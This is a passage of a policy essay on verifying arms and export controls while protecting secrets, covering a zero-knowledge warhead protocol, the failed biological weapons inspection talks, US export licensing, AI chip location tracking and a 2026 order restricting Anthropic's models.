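*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed a method that avoids the computer. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true but reveals nothing else. Cryptographers devised such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical claims, and some now apply them to AI models. The warhead protocol applies the idea to a physical object.

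In an example with marbles, Alice has two cups holding 30 each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. Out of his sight, she puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket and learns only that the cups held the same number.

For warheads, the method replaces the marbles with neutrons:

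1. The two sides choose a reference warhead that both accept as real.
2. In private, the host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. A detector that would count 300 neutrons behind a real warhead starts with 700 counts already on it.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under inspection.
4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, and the detectors add the neutrons that get through to the counts they already have.
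5. The two sides read the totals together. A real warhead adds 300 to the 700, so the detector reads 1,000.

Other detectors sit behind thicker or thinner parts of the warhead. Where only 120 neutrons get through, the host starts the detector at 880, so it also reads 1,000. An ordinary radiograph would show the warhead's shape in the differences between detectors, but here the starting counts cancel those differences, so the image is blank.

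The starting counts must vary slightly at random. A warhead that lets through 300 neutrons on average might let through 290 one time and 315 the next, and the typical variation is about 17, the square root of the average. If every detector started at exactly 700, an inspector who saw many readings could measure this variation and work back to 300. The host therefore uses neutrons to load the detectors too, so that the starting counts vary in the same way. The totals then vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, regardless of how many neutrons came through the warhead.

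If a fake lets through 400 neutrons, the detector will read about 1,100. That exceeds the expected 1,000 by roughly three times the normal variation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A better fake that lets through 320 would produce a reading of 1,020, which looks normal. To detect it, inspectors could use 25 times as many neutrons. The expected total would then be 25,000, and the fake's total would be 500 higher, again about three times the normal variation, which would now be about 158.

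A cheating host might start one set of detectors at 600 to suit the fake. But the inspector may put that set behind the reference warhead, where it will read 900, and the other set behind the fake, where it will read 1,100. The host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection once, and a 3 percent chance of doing so five times in a row with fresh detectors.

The detectors contain tiny droplets of liquid in a gel, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. They need no electronics, so no computer ever holds the warhead's measurements and neither side has to trust one to erase them. The inspector must not count the bubbles already in the detectors before the test, and those bubbles must look the same as the ones that form later. An honest host also has to line up the warheads exactly, since a misaligned warhead would spoil the cancellation and reveal part of its outline.

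### From metal cubes to warheads

The 2014 paper tested the method only in computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested it on real objects in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a reference pattern and in several false ones, then fired high-energy neutrons through them at bubble detectors. The researchers could detect the false patterns from the readings, but when an object matched the reference, the readings did not reveal how its cubes were arranged.

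The experiment showed that the cancellation works with physical detectors. But the cubes were ordinary metal with simple shapes, and nobody was trying to cheat. Real warheads contain material that emits its own neutrons and splits when other neutrons hit it. High-energy neutrons pass through different isotopes of plutonium in much the same way, so a fake with the right shape but the wrong isotopes might match in a simple radiograph. The 2014 proposal would add detectors to the side, which could pick up neutrons from fission, but the experiment could not test this because steel and aluminium do not undergo fission.

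Two real warheads of the same type might also differ slightly because of age or manufacturing. If inspectors treat every small difference as cheating, they will accuse honest hosts, and the readings will reveal how the two warheads differ. Allowing larger differences makes it easier for a careful forger to pass off a fake.

The largest gap is that the method shows that two objects match, but not that either one is a weapon. A host who supplied a fake as the reference warhead could pass off any number of identical fakes. Inspectors might instead choose the reference at random from warheads on active-duty missiles, since arming missiles with fakes would be a great risk for a country. They would then have to seal and track that warhead for as long as it was needed under the treaty, and do the same for every other type of warhead. They could also check the reference for plutonium with an information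 barrier, but then the two sides would again have to trust a device that either of them might have altered.

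## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

Inspectors at a nuclear plant weigh the uranium going in and out, and inspectors at a chemical plant can compare ingredients with products. Neither method works well for bacteria, because bacteria multiply. With enough food, one cell that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants a day later. A government could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and grow it again from a vial, and no accounts would show that the vial was missing.

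Inspectors can't learn much from the equipment either. Drug companies grow microbes in fermenters to make vaccines and medicines, and a weapons programme could use the same tanks. In the US State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley told other governments that almost any site doing biological work of any size could be diverted to weapons. He said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, which often opened, closed or moved. Chemical weapons ingredients are easier to monitor, because they are toxic and corrosive and relatively few plants have the equipment to make them.

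The Biological Weapons Convention also bans purposes rather than particular materials. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, explains this "general purpose criterion" in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Members may hold anything relevant to the treaty only for a permitted purpose, and the type and quantity must fit that purpose. A vaccine company may therefore have a good reason to keep a deadly bacterium. A chemical company can protect its secrets by letting inspectors test only for listed chemicals, but a similar test that found the bacterium at a vaccine plant would not show whether it was there for a permitted purpose. Inspectors would have to ask what the company was doing with it, and the answer might reveal the company's next product.

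The microbes themselves can be very valuable. A thief can grow more of a living production strain, whereas a chemical sample only reveals what the product contains. A 1999 American bill on the convention said that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment" and put the possible loss from an inspection in the billions of dollars. Mahley pointed out that a plant's total capacity also reveals the size of its market and its likely profits, and that its equipment layout may explain why it is more efficient than its rivals.

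### From an expert study to a draft

The convention's members knew early on that it lacked any means of checking compliance. In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, Tucker blames this gap for the convention's failure to prevent systematic violations by the Soviet Union and others. In 1986 members agreed to exchange information every year about their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association. The agreement was politically but not legally binding, and it did not allay suspicions.

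In 1991 governments asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was feasible. The experts had to judge each measure by whether it could distinguish banned activities from permitted ones, what it would cost, and how it would affect commercial confidentiality. According to a paper from the BWC Special Conference, members generally supported a legally binding agreement when they met in 1994 to consider the results.

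The member states of the Biological Weapons Convention gave the job of drafting the protocol to the Ad Hoc Group, which began meeting in 1995 and started negotiating a text in July 1997. By 2001 the text had grown to 343 pages, and much of the wording was still in dispute. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian chairman, replaced it that spring with a 218-page compromise.

### What the draft offered

*Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* (Issues in Science and Technology) describes the main elements of Tóth's text. Governments would have to declare the biodefence and biotechnology sites most easily diverted to weapons work. If a declaration raised questions, other members could ask for consultations, which might lead to a visit. A new inspectorate would also make "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. Investigations of suspected violations would follow a separate procedure.

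The negotiators took most of the confidentiality rules from the chemical treaty. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the rules as they stood early that year, when they included the same limit on what inspectors could request and a similar Confidentiality Commission.

Some of the rules were stricter than the OPCW's. Secrecy agreements would have had no time limit, instead of ending five years after an employee left. Employees would have needed the director-general's approval to give a speech or publish an article about the organisation's activities. The organisation would also have kept its access records for ten years and, as far as possible, stored confidential information in a form that did not identify the plant.

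By then the confidentiality article contained only four sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and its annex had six more. One dispute was whether the organisation, like its staff, could lose its legal immunity after a leak. Most negotiators had evidently found a way to handle secrets once inspectors had them, but they had more trouble agreeing on when to let inspectors in.

### The drug companies

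The main American drug industry association, Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), opposed only parts of the protocol. In August 2000, members of its committee on the Biological Weapons Convention published a joint article with biological weapons specialists from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that favoured stronger verification. According to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), both organisations supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, and both wanted managed access for every visit.

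FAS considered visits to companies that nobody had accused of anything essential. PhRMA thought these visits were not worth the risk to confidential information and to the sites' reputations.

PhRMA accepted investigations of suspected violations, the kind of inspection its members were least likely to face. An investigation would require evidence and a vote by the protocol's executive council, whereas random visits would go mostly to honest companies, since most companies are honest. But a system that relies on accusations may never lead to an inspection. The chemical treaty's challenge inspections have never been used, which makes FAS's case for routine visits look stronger now than it did in 2000.

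The two organisations also agreed that, if the protocol took effect, American law should let the manager of a private site decide what visitors could see. Under the chemical treaty, the leader of the government's host team makes that decision. A manager knows better than an official what is sensitive at the site, but may care less about how a refusal will look to other governments, and might protect a minor secret even if doing so caused an international dispute.

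Companies would also help prepare the declarations about their own sites, and the government could not submit one without their approval. They could also comment on proposed inspectors. Inspectors would not have to keep information confidential if it was already public, if they could prove they already had it, or if they had properly obtained it from someone else. These exceptions are standard in commercial contracts and would have protected an honest inspector who later worked in the same field.

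Drug industry associations in several countries shared American companies' concerns. They argued in the 1990s that regular visits could expose commercial information and lead to false accusations against innocent firms, according to IDSA's *The BWC and Industry*, an article from an Indian defence research institute. Two European associations published positions in 1998, and in July 2001 a European biotechnology forum issued a joint statement on the protocol with PhRMA and its Japanese counterpart. European governments evidently gave these concerns less weight than the US government did, because the European Union expressed disappointment when the United States rejected the draft that month.

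### Why the talks collapsed

On 10 July 2001 Mahley told Congress that the Bush administration had serious concerns but was still "grappling with its final decision", as reported in the US State Department's *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Fifteen days later he told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not accept the text, even with changes.

The broadest objection was that the protocol would not catch violators. Governments would declare only some of the relevant sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them, and receives 25 visits a year. If a weapons laboratory is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, inspectors have a 0.25 percent chance of visiting it in a given year, and they might not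 recognise it if they did.

That is too pessimistic, because Tóth's draft targeted the sites easiest to misuse. If half of all secret laboratories were at declared sites, the chance would rise to 2.5 percent, still far below the 20 percent that deterred the cheat in the earlier example. Random visits would therefore probably have needed to be combined with intelligence and with investigations of undeclared sites. Mahley went further, arguing that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information.

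Mahley also argued that visits would put commercial secrets at risk, and that a company could harm itself by trying to protect them. If a company covered a fermenter, a competitor or a hostile government could accuse it of making weapons. The company might have to uncover the fermenter to clear its name, and by then it might already have lost customers.

These two objections, that inspectors would learn too little about weapons and too much about business, are consistent because inspectors and rival companies need different information. A rival may gain something from knowing the size of a tank, while an inspector needs to know what the tank's owner intends to grow in it next month.

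Biodefence raised a similar problem. Researchers who develop vaccines and detectors against biological weapons have to study the weapons, and details of their work could show an enemy where the defences are weak. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme any participant had described, and so had more to lose than anyone else. Declaring all biodefence work would reveal too much, but if some were left out, a cheat could hide a weapons programme among the undeclared work.

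The remaining dispute was about trade. Some governments wanted members of the protocol exempted from the separate export controls that countries such as the United States imposed on biological equipment and materials. The American delegation regarded those controls as essential and refused to give them up in exchange for inspections. One delegation also demanded that the negotiators delete every reference to confidential commercial information, arguing that it concerned "only a few advanced countries".

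Commercial secrecy was therefore one cause of the rejection, but probably not the decisive one. Even if companies could have protected every secret, the United States would still have objected that the visits could not detect cheating and that declarations exposed its biodefence work. It had accepted some commercial risk under the chemical treaty, where it thought inspections were useful, and might have done so again if it had believed that biological inspections would work.

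Secrecy may also have mattered indirectly, by weakening the draft. Mahley acknowledged that the text included several protections the United States had demanded, and that some American conditions could in theory allow abuse. Each restriction reduced what inspectors could find on a visit, and the administration then cited their poor chances of finding anything as a reason to reject the protocol.

*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that other governments could have continued without the United States but decided not to "do a Kyoto", a reference to the climate agreement that Washington had also rejected. The Ad Hoc Group's last scheduled session ended in failure early on 18 August, according to *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001). The talks might have failed anyway, because the demands about export controls were still unresolved. Mahley had an obvious reason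 to emphasise those demands, but disputes over the same issue continue in Geneva today.

### Whether the chemical safeguards would have been enough

Three British specialists, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), replied in the subtitle of *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that the American decision was a "huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Supporters of the protocol could point out that its managed access rules were almost identical to those of the chemical treaty, which had satisfied the first American companies to receive inspectors.

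Drug companies were also used to inspections. Regulators already check that they follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on the quality of medicines, and countries often rely on each other's findings. According to a sidebar to the article by Klotz and colleagues, the arms control scholar J.P. Robinson argued that these checks would make it hard for a company to secretly produce banned agents. Robinson also thought that the chemical treaty offered useful parallels.

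Drug regulation shows that companies can let knowledgeable outsiders into a plant and stay in business. But a company has to admit regulators to sell its medicine, and it gains nothing comparable from admitting an arms inspector, who might come from a country with a competing industry. Robinson's conclusion that regulated plants are unlikely to present a risk also weakens the case for visiting them at all, since inspectors would do better to spend their time elsewhere.

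The Bush administration continued to reject the chemical model. In October 2001 the US State Department (2001) argued that nobody could draw up a reasonably limited list of sites to inspect. It expected visits to large numbers of legitimate sites to burden companies and universities "without providing meaningful verification gains". This objection is stronger than the one about secrets, because covers and confidentiality agreements cannot shorten the list.

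The chemical safeguards would probably have protected a plant's layout, records and customer list, since these secrets are similar in both industries. They would have worked less well for samples. A company could refuse to let a living strain leave the site, but an on-site test would often show only that the company had a microbe it was allowed to have.

Trial visits were the obvious way to find out how much confidential information an inspection would reveal and how often it would detect cheating. The 1999 American bill proposed a series of them at industrial sites, during and after the negotiations, to develop procedures that would protect companies and national security. Yet Mahley cited no trial results when he warned that inspectors might infer secrets from what they saw, and the joint article by PhRMA and FAS members cites none either. Neither side gave figures for the information revealed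 or the rate of detection.

A good trial would have to measure both whether company secrets leak and whether inspectors can detect violations. The chemical rehearsal at Luling, in which someone was appointed to act as a spy, tested only for leaks. A trial at a vaccine plant would also need a violation for the inspectors to find, such as a batch that the organisers had secretly removed from the records.

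### The working group since 2022

Governments did not seriously return to verification for 21 years. Dando and Whitby (2025) write in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* that it is hard to avoid concluding that two decades were wasted. In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group can make recommendations only by consensus, so any member can block them.

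In August 2025 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a combined text. The October version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), contained no inspection system and recommended another working group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures" and consider declarations, on-site checks and possibly a new organisation.

Under the October draft, the measures should not harm intellectual property or national security. Any procedure for investigating accusations would have to balance effective verification against protecting "confidential proprietary rights". The draft also encouraged governments to organise trials "in close cooperation with the relevant industries" and send the results to the new group. If companies take part, those trials could supply the evidence missing from the argument in 2001.

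The group did not finish in December 2025, so it held an extra session in February 2026. By then all the members agreed there should be a new group on verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to focus on Articles I and II of the convention, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Other governments wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises cooperation on peaceful biology. The members also disagreed about how to refer to "legally-binding" measures.

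At the August 2026 session, a Dutch diplomat proposed a compromise that followed the structure of Article I. The new group would discuss banned activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, and finally equipment and means of delivery. According to an automatic transcript published by the UN, the members accepted the proposal without objection.

By the end of that session, members had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). All the agreements are provisional until members accept the whole report, so the figure overstates how close the group is to success. The unresolved parts include some of the hardest questions, such as trade sanctions and how far the new bodies should need consensus. As in 2001, some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to export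 biological goods to them. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, and the United States has also opposed several passages.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse if members failed to agree. The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded members that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Even if members adopt the report, that will not change soon, because under the October 2025 draft the new group would normally deliver its own recommendations to a conference that CBW Events expects in 2032.

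## Export controls on technology and its users

The export controls that divided the negotiators in Geneva don't require the buyer's country to agree to anything. A government can refuse a licence simply because it distrusts the buyer.

Export controls also differ from chemical inspections in who sees a company's secrets. A chemical company opens its plant to foreign inspectors, while an exporter sends documents to its own government and nobody inspects its factory. If officials make a visit, it is usually to the customer.

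### A licence application

Suppose an American company wants to sell a 2,000-litre glass-lined reactor to a pesticide maker in Vietnam. It must first check the Commerce Control List, the American list of dual-use goods. The list covers corrosion-resistant reactors of 100 to 20,000 litres, which can make nerve agents as well as pesticides, so the company needs a licence.

Classification depends mostly on what a product can do, not on how the company makes it. The maker of a glass-lined steel reactor must disclose the reactor's volume and lining, which are probably already in its brochure. It does not have to disclose how it bonds the glass to the steel, which may be its trade secret.

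The application describes the reactor, gives its price, names the buyer and anyone else who will receive it, and states what the buyer will use it for. A competitor might value the commercial details more than the technical description, because they identify a customer before the sale is complete.

BIS, the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, then consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a series of committees and can reach the president. *Licensing*, the section of the U.S. Code on the procedure, requires quick decisions and entitles applicants to know why the government refused them a licence.

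The government can refuse the sale, allow it outright or allow it with conditions. John Harvey, a Stanford arms control specialist, described the usual conditions in a 1992 briefing to American and Russian scientists. The buyer declares the end use, promises not to divert or resell the goods without permission, and agrees to inspections (Harvey 1994, *Application of Verification to Dual-Use Technology Export Controls and Related Issues*). The exporter must keep its records of the sale for five years in case investigators want them.

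### Who may read the file

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the public release of licence applications, classification requests and the government's replies, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. The previous law had a similar rule, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted in a dispute over export records. In a case published by Justia, Commerce interpreted that rule broadly and refused even to name licence holders, arguing that their identities, combined with other available facts, could reveal competitively significant information.

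Government agencies can share company secrets with each other more freely than they can release them to the public. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the previous law barred disclosure only to the public. The Commerce Department could therefore give law enforcement and intelligence agencies much of the information it collected without first having to determine that sharing it served the national interest.

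The 2018 act does not let officials withhold the files from Congress. Since August 2025, the law has also required Commerce to report to two congressional committees on licences involving certain blacklisted companies in countries under American arms embargoes. Lawmakers therefore routinely receive the kind of information that Commerce once refused to give the public: the applicant, the item, the buyer, the estimated value, the decision, and the date, place and result of any end-use checks.

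The State Department's rule for weapons, *Disclosure of information*, also protects licence applications, but the public can normally find out which countries received licences for which types and quantities of arms. Voters can learn a good deal about government policy from such totals, which reveal much less to competitors than the applications would.

### Submitting encryption for review

Encryption software is harder to describe without revealing how it works. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, the questionnaire for these products, asks which algorithms the product uses, how long its keys are and how it generates them. It also asks for the makers and part numbers of encryption components bought from other companies, and how the product stops users from altering its algorithms. The answers could reveal the company's suppliers to a rival and show a hacker where to start an attack.

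A company that uses a published algorithm approved by an international standards body must explain how it uses the algorithm. A company that invented its own algorithm must also submit a description and the source code, the human-readable instructions programmers write. Companies with the most original work therefore have to disclose the most. The extra disclosure makes sense for reviewers, who can't look up a secret algorithm.

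When a company wants to export source code, BIS can ask for the sections that contain the encryption algorithm, the key management routines, and the related calls. The company can withhold the rest of the program. Like the chemical treaty's limit on what inspectors may request, this works only if the relevant part can be separated from the rest.

Companies can export many ordinary products without completing the questionnaire. Under BIS's License Exception ENC, they must submit a classification request and twice-yearly sales reports for more sensitive items, such as unpublished source code and products customised for governments. They can export another group of items, including encryption chips and software libraries, to a list of favoured countries as soon as they file a request. They can export these items to most other countries after 30 days, even if the review is still pending.

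In 2004, BIS also told applicants to send a copy of each request to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. The agency had the expertise to judge the products, but it also had its own reasons to look for weaknesses in them, because it breaks foreign codes. A rule against public release does not protect a company or its customers from the agency's own use of the information.

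### Checking the buyer

Before approving a sale, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, it can check that the goods are where they should be. In Harvey's time, commercial attachés at embassies and "flying squads" from the Commerce Department carried out these checks. Harvey called the department's enforcement staff "woefully undermanned".

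BIS now has its own export control officers abroad, but they can visit only a small share of buyers. In the early 2020s, BIS received roughly 40,000 licence applications a year and carried out about 1,000 end-use checks. If it had chosen licences at random, each would have had about a 2.5 percent chance of a check, and a buyer who diverted ten shipments would have had about a 22 percent chance of at least one. That is slightly higher than the 20 percent chance that deterred the cheat in the earlier example. BIS improves these odds by choosing risky buyers, but a check does not always uncover a diversion, and some checks concern goods that needed no licence.

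The buyer's government can refuse to let American officials in, and no treaty obliges it to cooperate. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods more difficult. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which usually cuts off most of what it wants to buy. The company may therefore suffer for its government's decision. The threat is strong if only American companies sell the product, but weak if the buyer can order it elsewhere.

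An honest buyer may also want to keep officials out because they might see its production lines, other suppliers' equipment or a customer's unreleased product. The buyer has no equivalent of the OPCW's confidentiality annex. American confidentiality law does little to reassure a Chinese chip company worried about American intelligence agencies, because the previous law allowed the Commerce Department to share information with them.

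### Attaching inspections to sales

Harvey asked whether governments could relax some controls if they could verify how buyers used the goods. The notes list methods including a register of dual-use transfers, exchanges of data, and inspections by the supplier's government or an international body. Inspectors would focus on the most important items and try to detect a militarily significant diversion early enough to respond.

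Harvey's main commercial worry was that American companies would lose sales. If an American machine tool came with inspectors and a similar Swiss one did not, many buyers would choose the Swiss one, including honest buyers with secrets to protect. Supplier countries would therefore have to impose similar conditions.

A more fundamental difficulty was that armed forces increasingly relied on commercial technology. Inspectors cannot easily keep a machine out of military use if the same factory makes civilian and military products. Harvey also found that experienced foreign engineers and technicians helped countries trying to build missiles the most, and inspectors checking end use cannot find out what those experts have taught their colleagues.

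An adviser to Russian President Boris Yeltsin called for close international supervision of Russia's sale of rocket engines and production technology to India's space programme. This did little to reassure the United States, which imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations involved. Supervisors could have monitored the engines, but they could not have stopped Indian engineers from using what they learned to build a missile.

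The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, deals with part of the problem of competition. Its 42 members include the United States, most European countries and Russia, but not China. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each member applies the lists through its own laws. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the arrangement sets de facto international standards for controls on military items.

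The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors and leaves licensing decisions to its members. Two members can list the same machine tool but disagree about whether a particular buyer should have it. According to SIPRI, governments also interpret some shared definitions differently, so exporters in one country face stricter rules than their rivals in another.

### Finding a chip after it is sold

AI chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers containing the company's chips into China. Officials cannot visit every data centre, so some lawmakers want the chips to help verify their own location.

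One method checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 3 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying the answer could make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the key and puts it in a computer in Singapore.

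In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary supporting delay-based location checks, Dorsey (2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100 chips. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not one building from the next.

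The delay alone reveals little about what a customer is doing, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines it with other data from the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that the software can also monitor power use and temperature. A record of power use could show when a laboratory starts and finishes a long training run, which is the sort of inference Daley warned about.

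The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, argues that chips already send out data on temperature and power, so adding location would require little technical change. This is a good answer to the claim that tracking is impractical, but customers worried about secrecy may wonder why a location check needs the other data. A system could instead report only whether a chip is in an approved area, much as an information barrier shows only a green or red light.

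### The makers' objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia later decided to require its own tracking software, which suggests that at least some form of tracking is feasible.

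Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that rely on the chips. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A chip can reveal its location without letting anyone turn it off, so Nvidia's argument applies more strongly to remote shutdown than to tracking. But buyers may find it hard to confirm that a chip does only what its maker has disclosed.

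Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia shortly beforehand. Fortune (2025) reported that they cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reject the idea, because Chinese customers might refuse to buy chips they thought Washington could control.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips and rent out computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would continue its own checks at customers' sites. Nvidia now does some of the government's verification, although it profits from selling as many chips as possible.

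### Remote users and the new bill

Customers who cannot legally buy a chip can still rent it over the internet, even if the chip never leaves its permitted location. BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that foreign data centres now need a licence if they provide more than 12 million "points of processing performance" to companies based in China. An H100 scores about 15,800 points by BIS's usual measure, so the limit would equal roughly 760 H100s.

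Companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely than usual to be diverted. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company that operates in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

Faisal also relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over their customer lists and each customer's computing needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The lists could reveal prohibited users, but Nvidia also learns from them who the neoclouds' best customers are. Neoclouds may have little choice, because Nvidia's chips are scarce and the company decides who gets them.

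The version of the Chip Security Act that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 let Commerce choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site, and gave it up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill does not require surprise audits, so a company could move evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman writes as a layperson, but nuclear inspectors' use of unannounced visits supports the objection.

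Congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text published on 8 December 2026 would require businesses to track their chips. The bill would also require Commerce to control remote access to AI chips by licence. The House had not yet voted on it. Nvidia had asked Congress to give the November rule a basis in statute, which suggests that the company was unsure BIS already had the authority.

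### When an AI model counts as an export

American export controls on AI have mostly concerned chips. The Biden administration briefly added the weights of some models to the control list, but BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025.

A government can still control an AI model in other ways. According to SIPRI, export law may treat a model as software or as "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Software may need a licence if someone specially designed or modified it for a controlled item, such as a missile. Technology needs one if it is required for the item to achieve its controlled performance. A general-purpose model seldom meets either test, because nobody built it for a specific controlled item.

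Even a model that is not on a control list may need a licence if the exporter is sending it to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. These "catch-all" controls depend on the buyer's purpose, which is hard to establish when the model also has many ordinary uses. Material already in the public domain is generally exempt, so the rules offer little control over a model that anyone can download.

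Enforcement is also difficult. A customs officer can inspect a crated reactor, but someone can send a copy of a model's weights abroad over the internet and keep the original. SIPRI says investigators may need digital forensics to detect and prove a violation. For a company, this could mean showing officials its access records and storage systems, which are also sensitive.

### The order against Anthropic

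On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut off the models for everyone. To block only foreign nationals, the company would have had to collect proof of nationality from every user, including Americans.

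The US Commerce Department used its power to tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence. These letters are unpublished and normally concern particular buyers that may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called this order unprecedentedly broad because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. According to the legal publication Lawfare, nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

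The legal basis was uncertain because users received the models' answers, not their weights. One theory was that those answers might contain controlled technical information. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a user has only "potential access" to answers the model has not yet written, which BIS has said is not a release of technology. If potential access counted as a release, a company might need licences for dangerous answers that nobody had asked for.

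About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Both models returned on 1 July.

An executive order issued shortly before the shutdown had created a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the action against Anthropic imposed the same approval requirement that the order had ruled out. In October, another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. These are fair descriptions of the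 government's power, but ordinary licensing also has published lists, deadlines and written reasons for refusals.

The action may also hurt other American companies. In the Axios article *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Chip buyers likewise worry about remote shutdown.

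### Testers from abroad

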